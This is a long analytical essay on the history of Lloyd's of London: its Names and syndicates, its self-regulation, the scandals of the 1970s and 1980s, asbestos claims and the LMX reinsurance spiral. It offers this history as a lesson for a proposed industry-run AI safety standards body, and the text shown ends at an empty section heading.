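# What the near-collapse of Lloyd's of London teaches about industry-run AI safety bodies

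## How Lloyd's raised money, took risks and governed itself before 1980

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market that grew out of a seventeenth-century coffee house and, for most of its history, wrote and policed its own rules. It nearly collapsed in the early 1990s, after losses of about £8 billion over five years fell on its private investors, and a public regulator now supervises it. Lloyd's went through most of the possible answers to the question of how far an industry can police itself while other people bear its losses. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models (known as frontier labs), plan to set up their own safety standards body. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety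 Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms. They have not yet set out what enforcement powers it would have. Meanwhile, members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create a federal regulator instead, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

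### From the broker to the Name

*The Lloyd's Litigation* (MacKenzie, 1996) explains that Lloyd's is a market in which, until the 1990s, every member traded on his or her own account. Lloyd's itself sells no insurance. The members were individuals called Names, who backed insurance policies with their personal wealth. They joined syndicates, groups for which a single underwriter accepted risks, and a Name typically belonged to several at once. External Names did not work in the market and relied on agents for everything.

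Suppose that a shipowner in 1970 wants to insure a vessel for £2 million. Only a broker approved by Lloyd's can bring in the business. The broker writes the terms on a sheet called a slip and carries it to the trading floor, the Room, to an underwriter whom the market recognises as a leader in that kind of risk. The leader names a price, say £40,000, and takes a percentage of the risk, say 10%. If the shipowner accepts the price, the broker walks the slip round to other underwriters until their shares add up to the whole. Long (1997), in *A structural analysis of Lloyd's of London*, a doctoral thesis by a working underwriter, describes this routine and puts the broker's commission at about 18% of the premium. (His figures cover 1985 to 1992, so they are only a rough guide to 1970.)

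At that rate the broker keeps £7,200, whether or not the ship sinks, and the syndicates share the other £32,800. The leader's syndicate gets £3,280 of that, and a Name with 1% of the syndicate gets £32.80, before expenses. If the ship sinks, the leader's syndicate owes £200,000, of which the Name owes £2,000.

Two kinds of agent stood between the broker and the Name. The managing agent ran the syndicate, employed its underwriter on a salary and handled the claims. The members' agent recruited Names, advised them on which syndicates to join and found them places. Some firms did both jobs. Agents charged Names fees and took a commission on profits, but the job itself did not make them liable for a share of losses. Many agents and underwriters were also Names, which gave them a reason to be careful because their own wealth was at stake. They also knew far more than External Names did when choosing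 how much of that wealth to put behind each syndicate.

Brokers had more influence than the route of the slip suggests. A former broker recalled in *changing nature of the broker* (The London Journal, 2012) that underwriters in the 1970s relied wholly on brokers for business. Large broking firms also owned most of the managing agencies, according to Pearson's *Delusions of competence* (2019).

The Name had very little say in what business was written. In *Arbuthnot and others v Feltrim and others* (1993), Mr Justice Saville noted that the agents had absolute discretion over this. Before 1990 a Name usually had no contract with the managing agent. The Name signed an agreement with the members' agent, who signed a second one with the managing agent. According to i-law, a legal reference service, it was unsettled until the 1990s whether a managing agent owed a duty of care to a Name with whom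 it had no contract. The House of Lords then decided that it did.

### What a Name could gain and lose

Each Name had several liability, which meant that he was liable only for his own share of a risk, "each for his own part and not one for another" in the traditional wording. He did not have to pay for another member of his syndicate who went bankrupt. His liability for his own share was unlimited, so he answered for it with everything he owned. English law treated him as a sole trader.

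He had to prove that he owned that wealth and leave a deposit at Lloyd's, which the market first made compulsory for marine business in 1882. He kept most of the wealth in his own hands, and it could go on earning money elsewhere. This was a large part of the attraction, and it probably also made the risk easy to forget in a good decade.

In a made-up example, a syndicate can accept £2 million of premiums in a year, and one Name backs £20,000 of that, or 1%. The figures leave out investment income and any reinsurance the syndicate buys.

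| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums received | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Claims paid over three years | £1,200,000 | £3,500,000 |
| Expenses and fees | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Paid to pass on remaining claims | £500,000 | £900,000 |
| Result for the syndicate | £200,000 profit | £2,500,000 loss |
| Result for the Name | £2,000 profit | £25,000 loss |

The underwriter could accept no more than £20,000 in premiums on the Name's behalf, but the Name's potential loss was unlimited, and in the bad year it exceeded £20,000. The most he could have made from underwriting that year was £19,000, if there had been no claims.

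### Three-year accounts and reinsurance to close

Legally, a syndicate lasted one year. The same underwriter might run it under the same number for decades, but each January a new group of Names formed it again, even if most of them were the same people. Because claims could arrive after the year ended, Lloyd's kept each year's accounts open for three years. For example, premiums for policies signed in 1970 went into the 1970 account and were held in trust, and no Name could draw a profit from that account until the end of 1972.

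Some claims would still be outstanding at that point, and others would not have arrived yet. The underwriter estimated what both would cost, and the 1970 Names paid that sum to the 1971 Names, who took over the remaining liabilities. This payment is the reinsurance to close (the fourth row of the table). A year later the 1971 Names paid the 1972 Names to take on what was left of both years, and so on. Long points out that the sum should grow as a syndicate ages, because each year passes on its own remaining liabilities and those of every year before it.

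The arrangement let Names collect their profits and leave. If nobody would take on a year's liabilities at an acceptable price, the year stayed open and its Names remained liable until the last claim was settled.

Everything turned on the estimate. If it was too low, the departing Names took out too much profit and the arriving Names inherited claims that nobody had paid them to cover. An independent buyer would have haggled. At Lloyd's the same managing agent commonly acted for both groups, so the price was one person's judgement, checked by an auditor. The estimates were in fact too low for a long time. In the Court of Appeal's *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), a case in which Names accused Lloyd's of fraud, the judges found no question that many syndicates had held too little in reserve as far back as the 1950s and 1960s. (Being wrong about the future is not fraud, and for much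 of that time few people could have foreseen the claims.)

That finding casts doubt on the profit record that attracted people to Lloyd's. By Long's count, Lloyd's paid its Names about £4 billion between 1950 and 1987 and lost money only in 1964, 1965 and 1966. It should have kept some of that £4 billion to meet old claims.

### The Central Fund

A policyholder with a valid claim could be paid first from the premiums held in trust, then from the Name's deposit and reserves, and then from the rest of the Name's wealth. If those fell short, the Central Fund could pay. Lloyd's set up the fund in 1927 and financed it with a small levy on every member's premiums. In 1923 a syndicate that sold credit insurance had failed through reckless underwriting, according to the company history *Lloyd's*, and the market's reputation depended on claims being paid.

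The fund protected policyholders. It paid only after a Name's own wealth was exhausted, so it did nothing to relieve a ruined Name. It also weakened the rule of several liability a little, since careful Names now paid a levy that might cover the debts of careless ones. And it must have reduced one source of discipline on underwriters, because customers who trusted the whole market to pay had less reason to ask whether a particular underwriter was any good. External Names had the strongest reason to ask but were badly placed to find out.

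### A committee of insiders

For much of the nineteenth century Lloyd's was a loosely run club. In 1870 its committee tried to exclude a member and found that it had no power to remove anyone who had been elected and had paid the entrance fee. Lloyd's went to Parliament, and the Lloyd's Act 1871 turned the club into a corporation under an elected committee of twelve.

The Act gave Lloyd's narrow powers. Under the procedure Long sets out, only the members could make byelaws, at a general meeting. A member could lose his place automatically for bankruptcy, fraud or a serious crime. Otherwise the Act punished only two offences, breaking the society's fundamental rules and discreditable conduct, both by expulsion. Two arbitrators first had to find the member guilty, and then four-fifths of those at a general meeting had to vote him out, with at least a hundred members voting. This could remove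 a swindler, but it is hard to see how it could correct an underwriter who was merely taking on too much risk. The Act also did not mention brokers, who later came to own much of the market. Parliament amended the Act four times before 1982 but left this constitution in place.

The committee's members worked in the market and went back to their own firms after its meetings. By tradition, according to i-law's *Supervision of Underwriting at Lloyd's*, the committee "did not interfere in market matters", meaning it did not tell underwriters what to insure or how. Exceptions often followed a scandal or a crisis. After the failure of 1923, for instance, the committee banned direct insurance of financial guarantees.

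The most useful reform came from an underwriter, C.E. Heath, who prompted a general meeting in 1908 to agree that every underwriter should produce a certificate of solvency from an approved auditor and keep premiums in trust. When Parliament first regulated general insurance companies the following year, it left the supervision of Lloyd's underwriters mainly to Lloyd's, as did later Acts. The Insurance Companies Act 1982 still exempted Lloyd's from needing a government licence, alongside friendly societies and trade union strike funds. Its requirements were premiums held in trust, a yearly audit with a certificate of solvency for each underwriting member, and an annual return of the business done. These helped ensure that claims were paid, but they did not cover what agents charged Names or told them about the risks.

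People thought this was enough partly because it had worked. Long describes the London insurance market as a kind of club, packed into a small part of the City, where people built reputations and guarded them jealously. A broker who misled an underwriter would soon have to face him again. Underwriters risked their own fortunes alongside those of their Names, and early syndicates were small; one with as many as ten Names was exceptional in 1890. Another reason, according to Pearson, was an exaggerated faith that insiders knew what was best for the institution.

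Both explanations seem partly right, but the first fits External Names poorly. Reputation works between people who deal with each other repeatedly and can tell good work from bad, as brokers and underwriters did. External Names never saw the slips and learned a year's result only when the year closed. By 1952 sixteen syndicates had a hundred Names or more, and the largest had over three hundred. Most of those Names cannot have known their underwriter as Heath's fifteen Names could have known him in 1887.

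### Kinds of self-regulation

Under self-regulation, firms make and enforce the rules that bind them. In its voluntary form, members agree on standards and follow them by choice or out of fear for their reputation, and no law compels them. Lloyd's before 1871 was close to this. By contrast, a self-regulatory organisation has binding rules and is supervised by a public regulator, although the industry pays for it and largely staffs it. FINRA, for example, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US government's markets regulator.

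Between 1871 and 1980, Lloyd's had statutory powers over its members, which a voluntary body lacks. But it had no public authority above it to check whether it used them, apart from the department that received its solvency returns. The AI labs' plan, as reported, borrows FINRA's design but leaves out the government supervisor, so in that respect it is closer to the old Lloyd's than to FINRA.

### Cromer and the search for capital

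Hurricane Betsy struck the United States in 1965 and helped cause the three losing years. Lloyd's also wanted to grow, but it could accept only as many risks as its members' wealth would support. It appointed a working party under the Earl of Cromer, a former Governor of the Bank of England, to consider how to increase that capacity. Its share of the world insurance market was by then falling, from about 2.0% in 1965 to 1.4% in 1975 by one estimate that Long quotes.

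The Cromer report, dated 1969 and issued in 1970, favoured letting companies become members. Lloyd's admitted no companies until 1994 and looked for more individuals instead. It had already opened membership to people of every nationality in 1968, and it made British women eligible in 1970. Pearson writes that in the same year it resolved to lower the amount of property a new Name had to own. The purpose was again to increase capacity. Goddard, writing in the trade paper *Insurance Times*, describes Cromer as the first of many reform reports and thinks that all of them had that ultimate aim.

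Raising money from companies would have spread the risk quite differently from lowering the property requirements for individuals. A company's shareholders can lose only what they put in, and a company that invested in syndicates would presumably have employed somebody able to question an underwriter's plans. The lower requirements brought in people whose wealth a bad year would use up sooner, and they joined with the same unlimited liability as the rich. Many of them knew little about insurance.

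This raised Lloyd's capacity, the premiums it could accept, from £503 million in 1967 to £1,882 million in 1977, before allowing for inflation. The committee that oversaw this much larger market still had to rely on the disciplinary procedure of 1871.

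## Scandals and a stronger self-regulator, 1976 to 1987

### The Sasse affair

In 1976 a syndicate run by the underwriter Frederick "Tim" Sasse began to run into trouble. According to Time's *Lloyd's Losses*, the syndicate lost nearly $50 million. It paid $22.7 million on some 1,300 fire claims in the United States and Canada, many of them from the South Bronx in New York, where arson was rife. The business came in through binding authorities, which let somebody else accept risks on an underwriter's behalf. The committee was mortified to find that it had no real power to stop Sasse, as Lord Strathcona, himself a Name, told the House of Lords in a debate printed in Hansard, Parliament's official record, as *HL Deb 01 April 1982 vol 428 cc1472-533* (1982).

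Sasse also reportedly wrote about three and a half times as much premium as the syndicate's limit allowed. A Name who had agreed to back £20,000 of premiums could have ended up backing about £70,000, with unlimited liability for all of it.

Thirty-eight of the Names faced demands averaging $448,000 each, but they refused to pay and sued Lloyd's. *Ultimate Risk, Adam Raphael* (2011), a review of a book by a journalist who was himself a Name, describes this as the first time in Lloyd's history that Names had refused to pay on the grounds that they were victims of fraud.

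The lawsuit let these few Sasse Names threaten everyone else's business simply by staying in court. Lloyd's needed a yearly solvency certificate for every member to obtain one for the whole market, which nearly a hundred regulators around the world relied on. It had great trouble getting certificates for members involved in lawsuits over their losses. Lord Mishcon, speaking for the Labour opposition, believed that some American banks had for a time refused to accept Lloyd's contracts as security.

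Lloyd's settled and took on part of the loss. Strathcona agreed with those who called this "blackmail by litigation", and he resented paying for other members' mistakes. The Earl of Onslow, also a Name, said in the same debate that the committee had paid because it might itself have been negligent, and that it meant to recover the money from its own liability insurance. The disagreement matters because Lloyd's later asked Parliament for protection against a repeat.

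### Fisher's diagnosis

In 1979 the committee asked Sir Henry Fisher, a former High Court judge, to lead a working party on self-regulation at Lloyd's. The committee was dealing with the Sasse affair and an embarrassing dispute over a claim for Fiat cars burnt in a ship fire. Fisher's terms of reference took self-regulation as given. The working party's report of May 1980 expressed no doubt that self-regulation would serve Lloyd's best, and did not examine the alternative.

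The working party was much tougher on how Lloyd's was regulating itself. Parliament had designed the constitution in 1871 for a society of about 675 members, and there were now more than 18,000. The committee's powers were no longer adequate. Brokers' ownership of managing agents also created a serious conflict of interest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Competition makes Lloyd's of London put its house in order* reported at the time that the eight largest brokers controlled the eight largest broker-owned agencies and produced nearly three-fifths of Lloyd's premium income.

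A broker acts for the customer, who wants cheap cover and quick payment of claims, while a managing agent acts for the Names, who want adequate premiums and want doubtful claims questioned. A broker who owns a managing agent therefore employs the underwriter he is supposed to bargain with.

Take the ship whose owner paid a premium of £40,000, and suppose that the proper price was really £50,000. At a commission of 18%, the low price costs the broker £1,800 and the Names £8,200. The broker may well think £1,800 worth losing to keep the shipowner as a client, and an underwriter whose salary he pays has an obvious reason to go along with it. (Agencies also earned commission on Names' profits, so a broker who owned one had something to lose from bad underwriting, though much less than the Names had.)

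Cromer had noticed this conflict a decade earlier but had not firmly recommended a separation. Fisher recommended that brokers give up their managing agencies within five years. He also proposed a new governing council with power to make rules, approve agents, veto the appointment of underwriters and investigate any firm in the market. Under his proposals, Names would get more information and a standard agreement with their agents.

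But Fisher wanted the council to keep the tradition of not interfering in underwriting. The new body would be able to punish an underwriter who cheated his Names, but it would still leave honest underwriters mostly to judge for themselves how much risk was too much. According to i-law, this hands-off attitude lasted until the late 1980s, even though Lloyd's had by then acquired comprehensive powers.

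In a written answer, a minister said that Lloyd's had commissioned the report and should bring forward the proposals, and that the government agreed Lloyd's should go on regulating itself (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 July 1980 vol 988 c368W*, 1980). Lloyd's had commercial reasons to hurry, since New York had just founded an insurance exchange modelled on Lloyd's.

### The Lloyd's Act 1982

Lloyd's promoted a private bill, the kind an organisation uses to ask Parliament for special powers. In November 1980 members backed it by 13,219 votes to 57 at a meeting in the Albert Hall, with many voting by proxy. The bill became law in July 1982 and took effect on 1 January 1983.

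Section 3 created the Council of Lloyd's, with sixteen members who worked in the market, eight External Names elected by other External Names, and three outsiders whose nomination the Governor of the Bank of England had to confirm. External Names made up about 80% of Lloyd's members but got 30% of the Council's seats. Lord Saint Oswald, who had resigned as a Name, complained that this would turn them into an underprivileged class. Fisher answered that their existing vote was worth little, because for as long as anyone could remember the members had elected only people who worked in the market. He was probably right, and eight guaranteed seats were an improvement. But the people who ran the market still had a majority on the Council, even though the External Names' money was at stake.

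The Council took over the power to make byelaws. Members could revoke a byelaw, but according to Saint Oswald at least a third of them had to take part, which meant organising well over 6,000 people, many of whom lived abroad. Section 7 replaced the old disciplinary procedure with a disciplinary committee and an appeal tribunal, both of which could compel witnesses and documents much as the High Court can. This dealt with one of the most obvious failings of the 1871 Act.

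The Act was meant to strengthen self-regulation, but its largest structural change became compulsory because outsiders demanded it. Sections 10 to 12 required brokers and managing agents to separate. Neither could own an interest in the other, and existing owners had five years to sell. The original bill did not include these sections. Peter Green, the chairman of Lloyd's, wanted to leave the matter to the new Council, which might have found a milder solution. The MPs examining the bill insisted on putting the separation into the Act, and kept to this after a broker's petition against it and six more days of argument. Lloyd's members supported the MPs in a ballot by 13,511 to 1,013. An inquiry at Lloyd's in September 1982 found that 308 of its 431 syndicates would have to change ownership.

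Lord Strathalmond, who worked for an underwriting agency, pointed out in his first speech to the Lords that the separation did not cover members' agents. A broker could still own one, and that agent might steer Names towards syndicates useful to the broker. Strathalmond added that he had yet to see a major conflict that the people involved could not settle without legislation. The rule lasted until November 2008, when its repeal took effect, as McGovern (2009) told the market in *Legislative Reform Act*. Earlier evidence in UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Appendices to the Minutes of Evidence* included a prediction that the rule would become irrelevant as companies replaced individual Names.

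### Section 14

The most contentious part of the Act was section 14, which protected Lloyd's, its officers and its employees from claims for damages by current and past members. As the Court of Appeal set it out, Lloyd's would not be liable to members, "whether for negligence or other tort, breach of duty or otherwise", for how it used its powers or failed to use them. There were exceptions for bad faith, routine clerical mistakes, death or personal injury, and defamation.

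Policyholders kept all their rights. A Name could also still ask a court to review a decision or perhaps to block it with an injunction. But if Lloyd's carelessly let a bad agent go on trading and the Name lost his house as a result, he could get no damages from Lloyd's unless he proved bad faith. (The courts later decided that Lloyd's owed Names no duty of care in any case.)

Fisher argued that without the immunity, fear of lawsuits would stop Lloyd's from regulating properly, and that all members would suffer if it avoided protective work. Lord O'Brien, a former Governor of the Bank of England, thought that without it able people would not take the jobs or do them with courage. Mishcon was uneasy about the clause but accepted that Lloyd's was unusual. A wrongly conducted hearing there could hold up trade around the world, unlike one at the Law Society, and Lloyd's might have to settle a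 weak claim just because it could not wait for the judgment.

Onslow replied that distinguished people already served on the committee without immunity. The Stock Exchange had none either, and it had recently suspended a firm without anybody suing. He also worried that regulators would have less reason to be diligent if they could not be sued for negligence.

Sir Nicholas Bonsor moved a compromise amendment, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 February 1982 vol 18 cc679-86* (1982), that would have let a member sue if the High Court first gave permission. This would have screened out the weakest claims while keeping some remedy for negligence, although a strong claim could still have dragged on and delayed the solvency certificates. The Act as passed does not contain the amendment. The supporters of section 14 had identified a real danger in the Sasse affair, but their clause went well beyond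 it, covering even cases in which no solvency certificate was at stake.

### Howden, PCW and the baby syndicates

Two more scandals broke before the Act came into force. An American broker, Alexander & Alexander, had bought the Alexander Howden group for $300 million and then alleged that $55 million was missing. It accused four Howden directors of secretly arranging reinsurance with offshore companies that they owned.

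The investigation led next to PCW, an agency headed by Peter Cameron-Webb and Peter Dixon, who had also sent syndicate money offshore as reinsurance premiums. Syndicates ordinarily buy reinsurance, paying another insurer to take over some of their risk. If a syndicate pays £100,000 to cover a loss so unlikely that £20,000 would have been a fair price, the reinsurer gains £80,000 at the Names' expense. If the agent who chose the reinsurer also owns it, he has paid himself the Names' money, but their accounts show only a payment for reinsurance.

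The Court of Appeal cites an estimate that at least £29 million disappeared in this way at PCW, and other estimates were around £40 million. PCW's agency belonged to a group of brokers, but separating agency from brokers would not have prevented the theft, because Cameron-Webb and Dixon needed only discretion over the Names' money and nobody checking where it went.

Baby syndicates were a more respectable way of doing something similar. An underwriter might run a large syndicate for External Names and a very small one for himself, the directors of his agency and a few friends. He saw every risk brokers brought him and decided which syndicate would take it.

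For example, suppose the underwriter is offered two risks at a premium of £10,000 each. He expects claims of £4,000 on the first and £11,000 on the second. If the large syndicate takes both, its expected profit is £5,000. If the baby syndicate takes the first and the large syndicate takes the second, the insiders can expect to make £6,000 and the External Names to lose £1,000. Pearson writes that unscrupulous underwriters also put their worst risks into "dustbin" syndicates of outsiders. According to the review of Raphael's book, people at Lloyd's widely regarded baby syndicates as acceptable until Lloyd's banned them in the 1980s.

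That attitude seems to have been common. In January 1984 the investigators of PCW wrote to Lloyd's that many senior people in the market "were not even vaguely aware" of an agent's basic legal duties. An agent must act in his principal's interests, make no secret profit and disclose whatever affects the relationship. Many of the market's insurance experts did not know that they owed these duties to the people whose money they were using. Lloyd's later censured Green, the chairman who had taken the bill through Parliament, for discreditable conduct.

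### A chief executive from outside

At the end of 1982 the Governor of the Bank of England persuaded Lloyd's to appoint a chief executive, which Cromer had suggested thirteen years earlier. The job went to Ian Hay Davison, an accountant from outside the market. He also became a deputy chairman and a fourth nominated member of the Council, which now had 28 seats.

Davison's main task was to build the system the Act had made possible. From April 1983 managing agents had to disclose their reinsurance arrangements, including any with related parties. This rule targeted the method used in the PCW affair. A new committee began to set standards for syndicates' accounts and for what agents told Names. In 1985 Lloyd's announced that it had expelled members involved in the Howden and PCW affairs.

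Davison left in 1986, after about three years. The Neill committee, which was then examining Lloyd's, said that his resignation had caused fresh controversy. John Smith, Labour's trade spokesman, told the Commons that Davison had found it impossible to keep his integrity in the job, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 January 1987 vol 108 cc1035-41* (1987). Smith spoke for the opposition, but the job was awkward even on paper, because Davison was supposed to regulate the firms in the market while answering to a Council on which people from those firms held 16 of the 28 seats.

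### The 1986 exemption and the Neill report

Meanwhile, Parliament was creating a new system to protect investors. Under the Financial Services Act 1986, much of the City would answer to self-regulatory organisations, which would answer to the Securities and Investments Board. FINRA has a similar position under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The government kept Lloyd's out of the Act. It asked Sir Patrick Neill, the head of an Oxford college, to find out whether Names had protection comparable to what the Act would give other investors. His committee, unlike Cromer's and Fisher's, was made up entirely of outsiders.

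Neill reported in January 1987 that they did not. His committee praised the speed of reform since 1982 but made 70 further recommendations. It wanted Names to have a direct contract with the managing agent, an ombudsman to hear their complaints, and written information about how members' agents chose syndicates for them. It also wanted underwriters to pass examinations. Its most important proposal was to end the working members' majority on the Council.

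| Members of the Council | Working | External | Nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Act 1982 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 27 |
| After Davison's appointment | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| Neill's proposal | 12 | 8 | 8 | 28 |

Neill rejected an outside supervisor, partly because a body overseeing Lloyd's would have to protect both policyholders and investors, whose interests sometimes clash. Policyholders want Names to pay in full and quickly, for instance, while a Name may have good reason to dispute a claim. This shows that Lloyd's fitted badly into an Act written for investors. It is a weaker argument against having an outside supervisor, because the Council had to balance the same interests and most of its members had a third interest of their own.

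Paul Channon, the trade secretary, welcomed the report in the Commons. Smith objected that the government should instead have asked what would restore confidence in Lloyd's. Several MPs from both sides complained that nobody had yet prosecuted Cameron-Webb and Dixon, who were apparently working as insurance brokers in Florida. Lloyd's could expel people for theft, but prosecuting them was up to the state. Hansard records that Channon answered "Yes, Sir" when the Conservative MP Nicholas Budgen asked him to warn Lloyd's within the next year that it must either do the job properly itself or face legislation.

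The threat was not carried out for some years. Late in 1990 an MP asked the government to review Lloyd's self-regulatory status in light of the conduct of several syndicates and the internal inquiries into them. The minister replied, in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 December 1990 vol 182 c346W* (1990), that Neill's recommendations had been implemented.

### The case for self-regulation

The defenders of self-regulation at Lloyd's had serious arguments. People who work in a market know where its abuses happen and can write rules to address them. They can also change those rules without waiting years for Parliament to act, and firms may be readier to obey rules that their peers have made. Fisher's working party could not see how Lloyd's would function in anything like its existing form under any other system. Clubbiness may also have contributed to the confidence in Lloyd's. In 1982 some 194 members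 of the House of Lords were also members of Lloyd's, and the Leader of the House advised them not to vote on the bill.

Strathcona stressed freedom. Some Names wanted high risks and high rewards while others were more cautious, and he thought Lloyd's was strong because it allowed both. He was also proud that, as far as he knew, no policyholder had ever suffered because of a failure inside Lloyd's. Lord Reigate, a Name since 1936, pointed out that nobody had to join.

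Writing in 1987, Davison still thought that self-regulation could work if membership was worth having, the rules had statutory backing, members accepted that they needed rules, and there was proper consultation inside and outside the market.

The argument from expertise is the strongest of these, though the letter from the PCW investigators weakens it. The record on policyholders was impressive, but Names paid for it. The arguments from freedom and choice depend on people knowing what they are choosing, and Reigate himself had doubts about that. When he joined, everybody drummed into him that he was risking his whole fortune, down to his cufflinks. He told the Lords that newer members read about the profits and forgot the risk.

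### What the reforms removed and what they left

By the end of the 1980s, brokers no longer owned managing agents, baby syndicates were banned, and an agent who reinsured with his own company had to disclose it. These changes dealt with the conflicts of interest known to have caused the scandals.

Other conflicts of interest survived. One firm could still act as both managing agent and members' agent, so the adviser who recommended a syndicate might also be paid to run it. Neill did not specifically recommend separating the two roles and relied on disclosure instead. A managing agent could still act for both sides when setting the price at which one year's Names passed their old claims to the next year's. Insiders could still use what they knew to put their own money into the better syndicates.

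The Council also had a conflict of interest, because Lloyd's needed new Names to grow and was responsible for warning them of the dangers. An episode from March 1982, two weeks before the Lords debated the bill, suggests how the old committee handled this conflict. The committee was considering a letter to agents about the growing number of asbestos claims. The draft told agents that they must inform their Names how far their syndicates were involved. Some committee members were unhappy with this, and according to the Court of Appeal the committee changed the instruction to strong advice. The day before, the membership committee had decided not to mention asbestos specifically in the briefing for interviews with prospective Names. The courts later rejected the Names' claims of fraud. Still, between 1981 and 1988 the membership grew from 19,137 to 33,532, and many of the new Names took on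 a share of the old asbestos claims.

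## How losses reached the outside investors, 1988 to 1992

### Old asbestos policies and new Names

A shipyard worker who breathed in asbestos dust in the 1940s might not fall ill for twenty years or more. Insurers call such risks long-tail because the claims arrive long after the premium. American asbestos manufacturers had bought liability insurance throughout those decades, and much of the risk ended up at Lloyd's. Bell's doctoral thesis, *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (2014), explains that Lloyd's traditionally sold this cover on an "occurrence" basis, which meant that a policy paid for harm that occurred while it was in force, however late the claim. A policy from 1955 could therefore still produce a claim in 1985.

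According to the Court of Appeal, fewer than 1,000 asbestos claims had reached the US federal courts by 1980, about 100,000 by the end of 1988 and about 450,000 by 2000. American courts apparently held manufacturers liable on whatever basis gave the claimant the best chance, and were just as generous when manufacturers claimed against their insurers. A 1980 US law made companies pay to clean up old pollution, and much of that cost also reached Lloyd's.

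The Names who had earned the premiums in 1955 did not pay these claims, because each year's members had passed their remaining liabilities to the next through reinsurance to close. In an invented example, the 1979 Names of a syndicate pay the 1980 Names £5 million to take over all its old asbestos policies. A year later the estimated cost of the claims has risen to £8 million, so the 1980 Names pay that much to the 1981 Names and lose £3 million. When the 1981 account is due to close, the estimate is £30 million and nobody will take on the liabilities, so the 1981 Names are left with £30 million of claims and £8 million to pay them. A Name with 1% of the syndicate loses £220,000, even if she joined in 1981, decades after the policies were written.

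All this depended on an estimate that nobody knew how to make. In June 1979 American lawyers for Lloyd's underwriters recommended setting aside $75,000 for each claim, and warned that they could not tell how many more claims would follow. A specialist at one agency noted the next year that the recommended reserves covered only known cases. An underwriter with 40 known claims would have set aside $3 million, however many more were coming. There were also reasons to keep reserves low. A larger reserve meant a smaller profit for the departing Names, and the Inland Revenue, which lost tax when reserves rose, questioned most syndicates about them every year.

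In February 1982 several syndicates' auditors wrote to Lloyd's that the liability for asbestos was impossible to determine, and asked for instructions. Lloyd's responded in part with the letter to agents that the committee softened the following month. Most syndicates went on closing their accounts, but eventually many could not. Bell reports that by 1988 some 57 syndicates had left a total of 97 years of account open, and that there were 317 open years by the time the 1990 accounts closed. In 1992 the analysts Chatset estimated that closing them all would cost £5 billion.

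A few syndicates had deliberately taken on other people's asbestos claims. Between 1974 and 1982 three well-known underwriters, Richard Outhwaite, Stephen Merrett and a Mr Meacock, sold run-off contracts, under which their syndicates took over the old liabilities of others in return for a premium. Andrew Duguid, a former Lloyd's official who wrote a history of the crisis, told Gregson and Lau, in *Back from the Brink*, that interest rates were high and the underwriters planned to earn more by investing the premium than the claims would cost. The contracts moved losses from many syndicates onto very few.

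### How the LMX spiral worked

An excess of loss policy pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount, up to a limit. Syndicates bought these policies to protect themselves against catastrophes, and the reinsurers who sold them bought the same kind of protection. Hardly anybody outside London wanted this business, so the reinsurers mostly reinsured one another. A risk that a syndicate had passed on could come back to it through a chain of contracts. The underwriter would not recognise the risk, because each contract covered a whole portfolio and did not list particular ships or oil rigs. Mr Justice Phillips, quoted by i-law, described this London Market excess of loss (LMX) spiral as "rather like a multiple game of pass the parcel".

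In an invented example, three syndicates each bear the first £10 million of any loss and buy £100 million of cover above that, A from B, B from C, and C from A. A has a £60 million loss, so it bears £10 million and claims £50 million from B. B bears £10 million of that and claims £40 million from C, which bears £10 million and claims £30 million from A.

A has already paid its first £10 million for this disaster, so it passes the whole £30 million on to B. B and C have paid theirs too, so the £30 million comes back to A. By this point A has used £80 million of its £100 million of cover, so it can pass on only £20 million and must pay the other £10 million itself. The £20 million goes round once more and returns to A, which now has no cover left and must pay it.

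| £ million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received, first time round | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Second time | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Third time | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth time | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total claims received | 140 | 100 | 90 |
| Recovered from reinsurer | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Left to pay | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The claims add up to £330 million, five and a half times the original loss, although the three syndicates together still pay only £60 million. Syndicate A pays £40 million of that, though its underwriter had expected to lose no more than £10 million.

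The syndicates in the example keep a total of £30 million, and claims jump when a loss exceeds that figure. A £30 million loss goes round once, costs each syndicate £10 million and produces £60 million of claims. A £31 million loss produces £301 million of claims, because the last £1 million keeps going round until A's cover runs out. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* found the same jump in a model of the loss of an oil rig insured by 200 London firms, with 100 outsiders sharing the lower layers of reinsurance. An insured loss of $300 million generated $600 million of claims, and one of $301 million generated just over $1.3 billion.

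The unexpected part of the loss falls on whoever runs out of cover first. If A had bought £200 million of cover from B instead of £100 million, A would have lost only £10 million and B would have lost £40 million, on a risk B had never insured directly. An underwriter who understood the spiral could therefore protect his own Names at the expense of another underwriter's by buying plenty of cover.

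The real multiples were larger than the one in the example. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 men. The insured loss was about $1.4 billion. According to figures Bell cites from the official inquiry, it led to 43,000 claims on 11,500 reinsurance policies, and gross claims were perhaps $15 billion, more than ten times the insured loss. Redmond (1990) repeated an earlier estimate of about $7 billion and pointed out that this was not a real cost. Hundreds of reinsurers took part in the spiral and many kept very little of each loss, so claims went round many more times than in the example. In a simple model of such an account that a working party of actuaries built in 1988, the amount each reinsurer kept affected the length of the spiral much more than the total amount of cover did.

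All this took time, but syndicates' accounts ran for only three years. The actuaries tracked one leading London reinsurer's losses from Hurricane Alicia, which struck the United States in August 1983. By the end of 1985 the losses were 24 times their level at the end of 1983, and by the end of 1987 they were 40 times that level. A syndicate in the same position would have had to close its 1983 account at the end of 1985, when only 60% of the eventual loss had appeared.

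Later losses moved faster, partly because Lloyd's had begun requiring syndicates to settle claims within seven days. But syndicates usually waited about 28 days for their own reinsurers to pay. Some ran out of cash and had to ask their Names for money, in the worst cases within 15 months of Piper Alpha.

### Why the cover was too cheap

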